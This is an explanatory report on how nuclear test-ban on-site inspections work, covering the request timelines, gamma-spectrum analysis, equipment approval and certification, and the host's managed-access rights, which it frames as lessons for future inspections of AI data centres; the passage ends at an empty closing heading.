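# Restricted equipment and managed access in nuclear test-ban inspections, and their lessons for inspecting AI facilities

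## How a nuclear test-ban inspection works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is a 1996 agreement that bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. States that join it also promise to prevent such explosions anywhere under their control. To check compliance, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors and, as a last step, on-site inspections, in which an international team searches a bounded area for evidence of a nuclear explosion. That area may contain military bases, laboratories or reactors that have nothing to do with a test, so the treaty also limits what the team may bring, measure and enter. Designers of inspections for AI data centres face a similar problem, because an inspector who can check what a facility's computers are doing may also be able to see software or data that the owner has good reason to keep private.

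The official text of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, published by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2022), sets no minimum size for a banned explosion. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all interpret the ban as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

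The treaty is not in force because it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The 44 are states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The United States, Russia and China are among the holdouts (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Overall support is much wider. By October 2026, 188 states had signed, and in July Tonga became the 179th to ratify (CTBTO, 2026, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*). Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

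Until the nine states ratify the treaty, the sensors run provisionally and no state can request an inspection. The organisation instead rehearses inspections in field exercises, and CTBTO's *Press releases* name Namibia as host of the 2026 exercise.

### Why distant sensors leave doubt

The sensor network, called the International Monitoring System, will have 337 facilities when complete. It records seismic waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Seismic stations are the main means of detecting an underground explosion, because rock can trap much of the radioactive debris.

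An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and sends out strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the line of travel. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, usually produces more shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, which works well for large events that many stations record and much less well for small ones. Even a clear explosion signal doesn't establish that the explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives shake the ground much as a nuclear device of the same yield does. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

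A dispute from 2026 shows how much doubt can remain. On 6 February a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. China called the charge "completely groundless" (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). A second official, Christopher Yeaw, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

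The international data do not settle the matter. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test if its yield is above about 500 tonnes of TNT. Both events were far below that threshold, and nobody could assess their cause with confidence from those data alone. The two statements are compatible, since the network can detect events too small for it to characterise.

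Outside analysts could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which fits an explosion. It warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and by Liang's account it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no indicators of a test on that date. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German policy institute SWP, also treats the seismic evidence as inconclusive but finds China's explanations unconvincing.

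If China did test, it may have muffled the blast by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large empty cavity so that much of the energy does not reach the rock (Michigan Public, 2026). Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the reduction in apparent yield at a factor of 70 in the best recorded case, in salt, and at 20 to 40 in the harder rock typical of Lop Nur. A 400-ton test there could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. At a known test site, analysts can sometimes detect signals of that size or smaller by comparing them with records of past tests, but identifying the cause is harder.

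A team on the ground could look for evidence that an earthquake or a chemical blast does not leave, above all the radioactive isotopes that fission produces. It could also look for the cavity made by the explosion, small aftershocks as the rock settles, and the shafts, pipes and cables used for the test.

### From request to report

States should first try to clear up a concern by asking about it, and a state questioned directly by another must answer within 48 hours. But any member state may request an inspection without asking first. The request must be based on data from the monitoring network, technical information that the state has lawfully gathered by its own means, or both. It includes the estimated place, depth and time of the event and a map marking the proposed inspection area. The area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across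 in any direction.

Those limits could matter in a case like Lop Nur, where the CTBTO's published coordinates put the two events of June 2020 roughly 59 kilometres apart. The true positions are uncertain, but if the coordinates are about right, no single inspection area could have contained both events.

The requesting state sends its request simultaneously to the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, the Technical Secretariat. Within six hours the Director-General passes it to the host, the state to be inspected, which then has up to 72 hours to explain the event. The Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval requires 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can bill the requesting state for the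 preparations and suspend its right to request another inspection.

After approval the Director-General issues the inspection mandate, the document that authorises this one inspection and lists its area, team, activities and equipment. The host gets at least 24 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The team may have no more than 40 people in the country at once, except during drilling, and none of them may be a national of the host or of the requesting state, under the Protocol text in FAS's *The International Monitoring System and International Data Centre Functions*. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists.)

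The team must reach a point of entry, designated in advance by the host, within six days of the Council receiving the request. There the host may check the equipment, and its officials brief the team on terrain, safety and confidentiality. The host must normally get the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of its arrival at the point of entry, and work in the area must begin within 72 hours of that arrival.

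If everyone uses all the time allowed, the first measurements come nine days after the request. The delay matters because aftershocks die away quickly and some of the most useful isotopes lose half their activity within days. It also shortens the first stage of the inspection, which ends with a progress report no later than 25 days after the Council approves the inspection. A team that started as late as the rules permit would have about 20 days in the field before the report was due.

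The inspection then continues unless 26 members, a majority of the whole Council, vote within 72 hours to stop it. That is fewer than the 30 votes needed to start an inspection. If the inspection continues, the team can use further techniques, but drilling needs separate approval, again by 26 votes and within 72 hours of the team's proposal. The inspection may last 60 days from the original approval, and the Council can add up to 70 more if the team shows that it needs them. Throughout, managed access lets the host protect unrelated secrets, but the host must give the team other ways to fulfil its mandate.

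When the work ends, the team and the host have 24 hours to review the preliminary findings. The host's representative countersigns the written findings to acknowledge their contents without endorsing them. The Director-General then shows the host a draft of the final report. The host has 48 hours to comment and to identify information that it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants kept inside the Secretariat. The final report, which goes to all member states, contains the team's factual findings and describes how much access the host gave. The Council then reviews the report and addresses whether anyone broke the treaty.

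### What the team may use, and when

The team may use only the techniques that the treaty lists. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* describes their order as less to more intrusive.

| Stage | Technique | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 days after approval | Position finding | The boundaries of the area and the coordinates of places in it |
| | Visual observation, photography, multi-spectral and infrared imaging | Disturbed ground or vegetation, man-made objects |
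| | Gamma radiation measurement | Radiation above the natural background, and the isotopes behind it |
| | Sampling of soil, water, plants, air and underground gas | Radioactive debris and trapped gases |
| | Passive seismic monitoring | Aftershocks |
| After continuation | Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys | Cavities and rubble |
| | Magnetic and gravity mapping | Buried iron, gaps in the rock |
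| | Ground-penetrating radar and electrical conductivity | Buried objects, cavities, changes in the water table |
| After a separate Council vote | Drilling | Radioactive samples from the suspected explosion point |

The initial overflight may last up to 12 hours in total and carry only binoculars, cameras and passive location-finding equipment. The team may use a gamma spectrometer only on additional overflights, which require the host's consent. If the host refuses, the team must survey radiation from vehicles and on foot.

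The CTBTO estimates that a one-kiloton explosion 200 metres down could leave a cavity about 17 metres across, depending on the rock. Seen from above, the cavity would take up about one part in four million of the largest permitted inspection area. Because the target is so small, the team searches for aftershocks early to work out where to look, using around 40 small arrays of four seismometers each.

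A cavity may be an old mine, though, and a buried cable may have nothing to do with a test. Radioactive isotopes distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, and inspectors usually identify them in the field by their gamma rays.

### Reading a gamma spectrum

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and isotopes of an element differ in their number of neutrons. Caesium-137 has 55 protons and 82 neutrons. Many isotopes are unstable and decay with a fixed half-life, the time it takes half the atoms to decay. Decay often leaves the new nucleus with extra energy, which it releases as a gamma ray. The ray's energy is characteristic of the isotope. For caesium-137 it is 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV), whatever the sample's chemical form or temperature.

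A gamma spectrometer measures the energy that each gamma ray deposits in it and counts the gamma rays in each narrow band of energy to produce a gamma spectrum. An isotope appears in the spectrum as one or more peaks at characteristic energies. The analyst calculates the amount of the isotope from the area of a peak, after correcting for the detector's efficiency. Many gamma rays escape the detector after depositing only part of their energy, which creates a broad background that can hide a weak peak.

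High-purity germanium detectors produce the sharpest spectra. Operators apply a high voltage across a germanium crystal and cool it to near the temperature of liquid nitrogen so that heat does not free stray electrons. A gamma ray frees about one electron in the crystal for every 3 electronvolts it deposits, or some 220,000 for a caesium-137 ray. The voltage collects the charge, and the size of the electrical pulse gives the energy. Because there are so many electrons, chance variation is small and the peaks are only about 2 keV wide. The caesium peak is closer to 45 keV wide in a sodium iodide crystal, which is cheaper and works at room temperature. Germanium can therefore separate the zirconium-95 peak at 757 keV from the niobium-95 peak at 766 keV, which overlap in a sodium iodide spectrum.

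Both of these are fission products. A uranium or plutonium nucleus usually splits into two unequal fragments, and the pair varies from one split to the next, so an explosion creates hundreds of isotopes almost at once. Some last for seconds and others for decades. Their proportions can date the explosion. It makes plenty of zirconium-95, with a half-life of 64 days, and very little niobium-95, with a half-life of 35 days. The niobium then builds up as the zirconium decays into it. After *t* days, the ratio of their activities (decays per second) is approximately

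Nb-95 / Zr-95 = 2.2 × (1 − e^(−0.009*t*))

which comes to 0.2 after ten days, 0.5 after thirty and 0.9 after sixty. An inspector who finds a ratio that matches the date of the seismic event has strong evidence, provided that heat or groundwater has not separated the two elements. Reactor fuel builds up its fission products over months or years and generally shows different ratios.

This dating method would not work at Lop Nur now. Any zirconium-95 produced there in June 2020 has gone through more than 36 half-lives, so effectively none remains. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and would still have about 86 per cent of its activity. But it has the same peak as caesium left by China's 45 test explosions between 1964 and 1996, so the peak would not show which explosion it came from.

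The trouble for a host is that an unrestricted spectrometer records gamma rays from every source within range, including sources that have no connection with a test. A good full spectrum can answer quite different questions:

| Peaks | What an analyst may be able to work out |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 at 186 keV, compared with a line from the uranium-238 decay chain at 1,001 keV | How highly enriched the uranium is |
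| Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 near 640 keV | Whether the plutonium is weapons-grade |
| Americium-241 at 60 keV, compared with plutonium | Roughly when a plant last purified the plutonium |
| Caesium-134 at 605 keV, compared with caesium-137 | How heavily a reactor has used its fuel |
| Cobalt-60 at 1,173 and 1,332 keV | Whether metal has stood near a strong neutron source, such as a reactor |

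Each of these depends on enough signal and not too much shielding. Even so, a host with a naval fuel plant or a warhead store inside the inspection area would have reason to worry. A former test site raises a further problem, because old debris contains information about past weapons that has no bearing on whether the host has just broken the treaty. For example, plutonium fission makes around ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 fission, so the mix of isotopes may indicate which material a past device used.

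Some unrelated peaks are also useful to inspectors. Most soils contain natural potassium-40, and inspectors can use its line at 1,461 keV to check that the instrument is reading energies correctly. The treaty nevertheless allows the host to restrict radiation measurements to showing whether the types and energies relevant to the inspection are present.

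## Who decides what equipment inspectors may bring

The treaty's members decide together which types of equipment inspectors may use, and the Technical Secretariat certifies each item before it travels. A host that worries about a gamma spectrometer cannot simply turn it away at the border, but it may check the equipment on arrival and, in some places, restrict how the team uses it.

### What makes equipment "approved"

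The rules are in Part II of the treaty's Protocol. The Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the treaty's members, approves a list of equipment at its first session (paragraph 36 in the text FAS publishes). Any member may propose items. Equipment counts as approved if its type is on the list and the Secretariat has certified it.

The host has a right to check equipment but not to approve it. The conference adopts the equipment list, and the future host is only one of its members. Under Article II of the treaty, the conference seeks consensus on matters of substance, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide after a 24-hour delay. The other members can therefore outvote a state that objects to an instrument, and a state facing an inspection cannot reopen the list.

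The list must cover both the core equipment that inspectors use to carry out the permitted techniques, such as a detector, and the auxiliary equipment they need to work effectively and on time, such as the detector's tripod.

The mandate for each inspection includes its own equipment list. The Director-General may update the list if the Executive Council lets the inspection continue or approves drilling, and must tell the host immediately of any change.

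The Secretariat certifies that it has calibrated, maintained and protected the equipment. It supplies documents and attaches seals so that the host can recognise certified equipment. Member states may also provide equipment of the listed types and are then responsible for maintaining and calibrating it.

| Power | Who holds it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a type of equipment | The conference of all members | What inspectors may use in any inspection |
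| Certifying and sealing an item | The Technical Secretariat | Whether this particular item is fit for use |
| Excluding an item on arrival | The host | Whether the item lacks approval or certification, or falls outside the mandate |
| Restricting use in the field | The host | Where and how the team may use an item already in the country |

Paragraph 50 bars the host from otherwise restricting the entry of approved equipment that conforms to the mandate. *On-Site Inspections*, a US article-by-article analysis of this part of the Protocol, calls the host's power a "limited right to check and exclude". On its reading, the host may not exclude an item that is approved, certified and listed in the mandate. Paragraph 50 also protects the use of such equipment, but only "in accordance with the provisions of the Treaty", which include managed access. Inspectors can therefore be allowed to bring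 a spectrometer through the point of entry but not to use it at a particular building.

Radios and satellite phones are an exception, because the host has a say over their use that it does not have over an approved seismometer, even when they are approved too. Inspectors have the right to communicate with each other and with the Secretariat at all times. But under paragraph 62, they need the host's consent to use their own equipment for this, and they may use it only to the extent that the host does not give them access to other telecommunications. If the team has to use the host's lines, it may send its messages to the Secretariat in code.

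### The check at the point of entry

The host knows in advance what is coming. The notice of the team's arrival includes the mandate and therefore the equipment list. The notice may also ask the host to lend equipment, and the host must comply as far as it can. After that, the check runs as follows:

1. On arrival, the head of the team hands over the mandate and an initial inspection plan, and the host's officials brief the team.
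2. With team members present, the officials check that the equipment has approval and certification. In practice they compare the items with the mandate and examine the seals and papers.
3. The host may exclude any item that fails on one of these points. It has to admit the rest.
4. The host must then do everything in its power to get the team and its equipment to the inspection area in time.

A slow check does not extend the 36 hours for reaching the area or the 72 hours for starting work. Each state must choose its points of entry so that every possible inspection area is within 24 hours' travel of one. If the journey takes the full 24 hours, 12 hours remain for the handover, the briefing and the check.

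The US analysis gives the host slightly longer, because it does not count the time the team spends presenting its mandate and plan toward the 36 hours. That reading is open to dispute, because the Protocol counts the 36 hours from arrival and applies the same phrase, "without prejudice to the time-frame", to both the presentation and the equipment check. The 72-hour limit applies either way.

Twelve hours is not long to check an inspection team's equipment. In September 2012 the Secretariat rehearsed the arrival and departure phases of an inspection, which involved moving 65 tonnes of equipment. To check all of it in 12 hours, a host would have to clear more than five tonnes an hour, so a real check would probably rely heavily on seals and samples.

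*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) sets out practical advice from the exercise. Participants wanted the check to start as early as possible, alongside the other discussions. Rainier Arndt, who ran the Secretariat's equipment section, proposed that a senior inspector attend throughout and that one team member keep the records of every unsealing and resealing. Another idea was to let a host representative watch the Secretariat pack the equipment, if both sides agreed, so that part of the work would be done before the 36 hours begin.

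The team may also need different equipment when it moves on to the later techniques, such as magnetic mapping and ground-penetrating radar. The workshop found that procedures for checking this equipment still needed work.

### What a seal can prove

Intact seals and matching papers are good evidence that an item is the one the Secretariat certified and that nobody has opened it since, but they don't show what its electronics can do. If a camera already contained a hidden transmitter when the Secretariat sealed its case, the transmitter would get through the check at the point of entry.

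The host can do little to look for such a thing itself. Paragraph 51 lets it check that equipment is approved and certified, but does not mention testing or dismantling. The Protocol also makes approved equipment inviolable, subject to the treaty's other provisions. So the host has to trust the Secretariat's examination, and the Secretariat may not have had the item for long. For the 2014 field exercise, the Secretariat could use its own stock, long-term loans and other contributions from states, and commercial rentals. A host would have good reason to ask for independent tests of a spectrometer from a rival.

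By 2012 the Secretariat had a written certification procedure with six stages. Arndt explained that the technical work (maintenance, calibration, testing, cleaning and decontamination) takes place before anyone requests an inspection, and that the last stage is only paperwork and a signature. This is sensible because the team has to leave quickly, but the signature is only as reliable as the Secretariat's control over the item since the tests.

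Specifications can rule out some unwanted functions from the start. Draft camera entries from 2011 exclude internal image storage and require removable memory with protection against rewriting. The user must also be able to disable Bluetooth, wi-fi and any other built-in communications on the larger still camera. All the pictures are therefore on the memory card. The experts who wrote the entries agreed to treat that card as the "photographic original", which the host has a right to keep. But somebody still has to confirm that the camera meets the specification, which a host official cannot do by looking at a seal.

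### How the draft list took shape

Work on the list began in 1997, at the first workshop on inspections, according to CTBTO (2021). Until the treaty takes effect, a Preparatory Commission of the states that have signed is responsible for drafting it, in particular the Commission's verification committee, Working Group B. Because nobody had ever carried out such an inspection, experts started from the traces an explosion might leave and worked out which instruments could find them.

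Between September 1998 and June 2001, Working Group B accepted specifications for most of the techniques, at first only for testing and training. It accepted those for aftershock monitoring in 1998 and for gamma and xenon measurements in 1999. It added position finding, visual observation and photography in May 2000, and magnetic, gravity, radar and conductivity surveys in 2001. Ten years later it had still accepted none for argon detection, multi-spectral imaging, resonance seismometry, active seismic surveys or drilling.

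The early papers were long. The UN's *On-site inspection equipment* (1999), for example, has 86 pages of data sheets for visual, sampling, communications, safety and support items. Papers from 2000 cover cameras, position finding and a hand-portable gamma search tool. By 2011, experts considered the noble gas specifications from the late 1990s largely obsolete, and digital cameras had replaced the film and instant cameras that the first drafters had in mind.

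*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes an attempt to update the list. In May 2011 six groups of experts met in Baden, Austria, to rewrite the entries for the techniques allowed in the first 25 days. They took the format from the equipment list of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Each entry had columns for a description, general and specific operational requirements, certification criteria, technical specifications and calibration.

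The entries generally set levels of performance and do not name makes or models. Their detail varies a great deal. The draft gives weights for two geologist's hammers (0.5 kg for the pick and 1.25 kg for the sledge), but for the soil-sampling kit it gives little more than a purpose. Three of the more technical entries show what the experts could and could not settle:

| Equipment | What the 2011 draft specified | What it left open |
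|---|---|---|
| Handheld gamma search tool | Under 10 kg, over 8 hours on battery; as an example, a sodium iodide crystal of at least 2 inches | Certification |
| Germanium spectrometer for field use | Range of 25 keV to 3 MeV, resolution better than 2.5 keV for cobalt-60, at least 1,024 energy channels | Maximum weight, certification, limits on what it reports |
| Seismic digitiser | At least 500 samples a second on six or more channels, about 2 kg at most | Certification, electrical grounding, data authentication |

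The radiation group added the germanium spectrometer in place of a more limited search tool, and removed portable alpha and beta detectors as impractical. The spectrometer gives inspectors much sharper spectra in the field, which also gives a host more cause for concern. The group had not worked out how to restrict what the instrument reports, and it "highly recommended" further discussion of measurement restrictions and of the isotopes that inspectors should look for.

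The host has a right to keep a portion of each sample, but noble gas experts disagreed about when the inspection team would have to divide it. Some assumed that the team would have to divide the raw gas at the collection point, and others that it could wait until after processing and measurement. The two approaches would require different equipment, so the experts asked the Preparatory Commission to decide.

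The groups also had no common view on where certification criteria belong. The photography group wanted to move them from the list to the Secretariat's own inventory documents. The radiation group marked its criteria "to be determined" and expected certifying its instruments to be complicated. The choice affects how much control the members have, because the conference votes on criteria that are in the list. If the criteria are in an internal document instead, a host may also have less to check a certificate against.

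By the end of 2012 Working Group B had approved a template for the list. Participants in the 2012 workshop thought the equipment list in each mandate should be fairly simple, with detailed descriptions in separate packing documents. They had seen staff have major problems producing a complicated list in an exercise that April, because the equipment database was not fully working. A simple list would also leave the host fewer small mismatches to use as grounds for exclusion.

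The Secretariat's 2016–2019 action plan produced the first comprehensive draft of the equipment list. The draft covers every permitted technique except drilling, and the signatory states were reviewing it in mid-2021. The list cannot become final until the conference meets, and CTBTO (2025) says the Preparatory Commission is still preparing for that first session. No equipment has therefore been approved as the treaty requires. The Secretariat buys and borrows equipment for testing, training and exercises, including the Namibia exercise, which CTBTO (2026) describes as the first of its kind since 2014.

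The list also depends on a second unfinished document, the Operational Manual for On-Site Inspections. Paragraph 36 leaves the specifications for using the equipment to this manual and requires them to take account of safety and confidentiality. Drafting was under way by August 1999, when the UN's *Drafting elements of on-site inspection operational manual* (1999) gave 109 pages of "initial rolling text" for two sections of one chapter. By 2012 the Secretariat was working from a "Model Text" for the draft. Like the list, the manual needs the conference's approval.

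### New firmware and unlisted accessories

Suppose the team brings a germanium spectrometer with new firmware, the software built into the instrument. The 2011 entry specifies an energy range, a resolution and a number of channels. A firmware update can leave all three unchanged, in which case the spectrometer would still be of an approved type. The host would have no ground for excluding it if the Secretariat installed the update before certifying and sealing the instrument, but would have a good case if somebody installed it afterwards, because the certificate would describe an earlier version.

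The seismic experts at the 2011 workshop wanted entries general enough that a minor upgrade, such as new firmware, would not need new approval. That seems right for a seismic digitiser, especially as the conference would normally meet only once a year. General entries are riskier for a spectrometer that hides part of what it records, because the firmware may control what the inspectors see, and an update could remove the host's protection without changing any figure in the list entry.

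It would be better to catch this through certification than through the list. The certificate could specify the firmware version, and the Secretariat could retest the measurement restriction after every update. The seismic experts had already noted that future certification would have to consider what equipment does, "including any measurement restrictions".

Accessories are harder, because the Protocol makes no general allowance for them. The experts wrote many of them into the entries. They listed "cables with connectors" for the seismic stations, so a spare cable should be allowed. They also changed "shovel" to "digging tool", since the right tool depends on the seismometer and the ground.

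A host might be able to exclude a telephoto lens, even though it would have to admit the camera. The draft entry for the larger still camera calls for lenses in a range of 24 to 85 millimetres, with the word "minimum" in square brackets, which usually means in diplomatic drafts that a word is not yet agreed. If the word stays, the lenses must cover at least that range and may go beyond it. If it is removed, a host could argue that 85 millimetres is the limit and exclude a longer lens, which might show a distant building in detail.

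Losing an accessory can matter more than that. Inspectors calibrate a spectrometer with small radioactive sources, such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60. The 2011 draft mentions these sources under calibration but doesn't list them separately, although participants agreed at the end of the workshop that the list had to include special calibration equipment. If a host excluded the sources, the team could still check one point on the energy scale against natural potassium-40, but it would have trouble confirming the detector's efficiency, which it needs to calculate how much of an isotope it has found.

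The 2012 participants preferred certifying whole systems, which would help here because one certificate could cover the detector, its cables and its sources. Still, paragraphs 50 and 51 do not name anyone to settle a dispute at the point of entry. A host that wrongly kept out an item would be breaking the treaty, but the team would have to start work within 72 hours even without the item.

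## What the host may withhold and what it owes in return

The managed access rules let the host keep a spectrometer away from the place the team wants to measure, which leaves it of little use even if it has passed the check at the point of entry. But *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) explains that a host that shuts inspectors out completely must offer other evidence of compliance.

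Article IV of the treaty text published by CTBTO sets out the general terms. Paragraph 57 defines "access" broadly to include both the entry of people and equipment and the work they do inside. A host that lets inspectors walk up a hillside but forbids them to take soil has therefore restricted access and owes them something in return.

The host may take whatever measures "it deems necessary" to protect national security and unrelated confidential information, so the host makes the first judgement about what is sensitive. It may also take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied with the treaty, and it must not impede the inspection team's movement around the area. It may not use its rights to conceal a violation. Under paragraph 58, the team must start with the least intrusive procedures wherever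 possible and seek only the information it needs.

Part II of the Protocol names five measures that the host may take:

| Measure | When the host may use it | Limit | What the host still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrouding | Displays, stores or equipment are sensitive | None on size or number | Another way to show that the covered object is unrelated to a test |
| Restricting radiation measurements | A measurement could reveal unrelated secrets | The team must still learn whether relevant radiation is present | Alternative means, if the mandate requires more than that |
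| Restricting samples | Taking or analysing a sample could reveal unrelated secrets | The team must still learn whether relevant products are present | Alternative means, if the mandate requires more than that |
| Deferring entry to buildings | Automatically, during the first stage of the inspection | Ends when the inspection continues; special rule for mine entrances | Entry on negotiated terms, if the team shows that it needs it |
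| Declaring restricted-access sites | The host considers a location sensitive | 4 square kilometres each, 50 in total | Work at the boundary, a view of open ground, and entry for a few inspectors if the team shows that it needs it |

The list is open-ended, so a host may come up with other measures. Whichever measures it uses, paragraph 88 obliges it to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspection mandate through alternative means. The treaty gives no examples of these, so the host and the team have to work them out during the inspection.

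### Covers, measurements and samples

Shrouding is the simplest measure. A host can put a tarpaulin over a missile on its trailer or a screen in front of a control panel, and the Protocol does not require it to ask first. If the team suspects that the tarpaulin hides drilling equipment, the host might lift one corner or let an inspector hold a radiation detector against the cover. The host would find it harder to justify covering bare ground, because the Protocol refers to shrouding "sensitive displays, stores, and equipment".

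Under paragraph 89, the host may limit radiation measurements to the "presence or absence" of what is relevant, which experts have since narrowed to 17 particulate isotopes. If the host reads this strictly, inspectors might learn that zirconium-95 and niobium-95 are both present but not their ratio, which they would need to date the explosion. The instrument could instead report that ratio and nothing else about the spectrum.

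A sample is riskier for the host than a restricted measurement because a laboratory can later test the sample for something else. The Protocol therefore requires the team to analyse samples on site whenever possible, and the host's representatives may watch. The team may send a sample abroad only if it shows that the necessary analysis cannot be done on site.

A sample that does leave must go to at least two laboratories designated by the organisation. Using more than one laboratory guards against error but gives more people access to the material. The Director-General is responsible for keeping the samples secure and confidential, and the host may ask for any unused portion back. The host sees the laboratory results first and can comment on them. The results then go to all member states, along with details of the equipment and methods the laboratories used.

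### Buildings

Inspectors have no general right to enter buildings during the first stage. They may have to wait until day 28 of the normal 60, once the Council has had its allotted time to consider their progress report. A team that badly needs to see inside a building therefore has a reason to submit its report early.

The exception is a building that contains the only way into a mine, a large cavern or other excavation. Inspectors may pass through it from the start, but only to get underground and only along the route the host directs. Without this exception, a host could keep inspectors out of a shaft for the first month by putting a shed over it.

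Once the inspection continues, the team has to convince the host that it needs to enter a building to fulfil its mandate and that it could not do the work from outside. The head of the team then names the building, the purpose, the number of inspectors and what they intend to do, and the two sides negotiate the terms. The host may restrict entry, but may prohibit it only "in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification".

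### Restricted-access sites

The host can also declare whole areas of land sensitive. Each of these restricted-access sites may cover up to 4 square kilometres, and together they may cover up to 50, which is 5 per cent of the maximum inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres.

The host may restrict up to 50 square kilometres, whatever the size of the inspection area. It could therefore restrict 20 per cent of a 250-square-kilometre area, or half of a 100-square-kilometre one. A requesting state that proposes a small area, perhaps to make its request look reasonable, lets the host restrict a larger share of it.

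Suppose a host with a large military base uses nearly all of its allowance in one place. Twelve square sites, each 2 kilometres on a side, take up 48 of the 50 square kilometres allowed. The Protocol requires at least 20 metres between sites. If the host leaves only that much and arranges the twelve in three rows of four, they form a block about 8.1 kilometres long and 6 kilometres wide, divided by narrow corridors.

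With those corridors, no point in the block is more than 1 kilometre from a boundary. If the sites could touch, the middle of the block would be 3 kilometres from the nearest place where inspectors could work. The size limit has a similar effect on a site of any shape. Even in a circular site of 4 square kilometres, the centre is only about 1.1 kilometres from the edge.

Each site must have clearly defined and accessible boundaries, and the team may place equipment right up to them. It may also look at all open places inside. How much this helps depends on the technique:

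- Seismometers work well, because waves from an aftershock travel through the rock beneath the site. Instruments on several sides can locate an aftershock under ground that no inspector has entered.
- Air samplers can collect gas or dust that drifts across the boundary, if the wind is right.
- Gamma spectrometers are poor at this distance. Air absorbs or scatters about 60 per cent of caesium-137's gamma rays in every 100 metres, so only about one in ten thousand would get through a kilometre of air unaffected. The rays also spread out as they travel, which weakens the signal further.
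- Visual observation covers open ground but not the inside of a building or the far side of a hill.

The host does not have to announce its sites when the team arrives. At the first briefing it may point out locations that it considers unrelated to the inspection, but it does not have to present a site's size and boundaries until the team seeks access to a place that includes part of it. The host can therefore avoid giving the team a map of its most sensitive locations on the first day. However, the team may plan to survey a valley and learn that the plan is unworkable only when it asks to enter.

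If work outside a restricted-access site is not enough, the team can ask to enter. As with a building, it must credibly demonstrate to the host that it needs to enter and could not do the work from outside. Some of its members then "shall be granted access" to carry out specific tasks, with details negotiated between the two sides, and the host may cover anything unrelated to the inspection. The host's right to prohibit entry to buildings in exceptional cases is not repeated in the rule for these sites. A team could reasonably argue that this gives it a stronger claim to enter a restricted-access site than a building, though a host could answer that paragraph 88 gives it the final decision on "any access".

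### Photographs, flights and unrelated information

The host can also control some of what the team takes home. It may examine every photograph and keep any picture, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may keep the originals and first-generation copies and provide its own camera operator to take the pictures the team requests. The host and the team can also put a photograph under joint seal. That could help in a dispute, because the image would be preserved as possible evidence without leaving the host's territory.

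The host may examine measurements and receive duplicates, but the Protocol does not give it the same right to keep them as it has with photographs. A host worried about a gamma spectrum therefore has good reason to restrict the measurement beforehand, because it cannot simply remove the sensitive part afterwards.

Paragraph 60 contains a more general protection. The team may not seek or document information that is clearly unrelated to the inspection, and it must return any material later found to be irrelevant. If asked, it must also give the host copies of the data it collects, and CTBTO's *On-site inspection* extends this sharing to samples. The duty to return material is easy to meet for a soil sample, but it protects information less well, because an inspector cannot give back a number read off a screen and somebody may copy a memory card before it is returned.

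The detailed rules for handling information are left to the unfinished operational manual. According to JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, the committee responsible for the manual spent more than five years on the first reading alone.

Overflights have their own rules, partly because inspectors in an aircraft can see over fences. Over sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, the host may restrict the altitude, the number of passes, the time spent hovering, the type of aircraft, the number of inspectors on board and the kinds of observation they make. It may ban a flight over such a site only in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification. The host can provide the aircraft and crew, and may put two representatives on board alongside up to four inspectors. The maximum altitude is 1,500 metres, so the host cannot protect a site by making the aircraft fly higher.

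The host's duty to offer an alternative arises more easily with flight restrictions than with buildings. If the team considers that a flight restriction may impede its mandate, the host must make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means of inspection, even if the team has not credibly demonstrated the problem to the host. An extra ground survey might be enough, although it would use up time.

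The requesting state may also want to send an observer, who could well come from a rival government. The observer may communicate with that government's embassy throughout the inspection, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The host should normally accept the proposed observer. It may refuse, but the inspection report must then record the refusal. An accepted observer can enter only the parts of the inspection area that the host allows.

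### When the host and the team disagree

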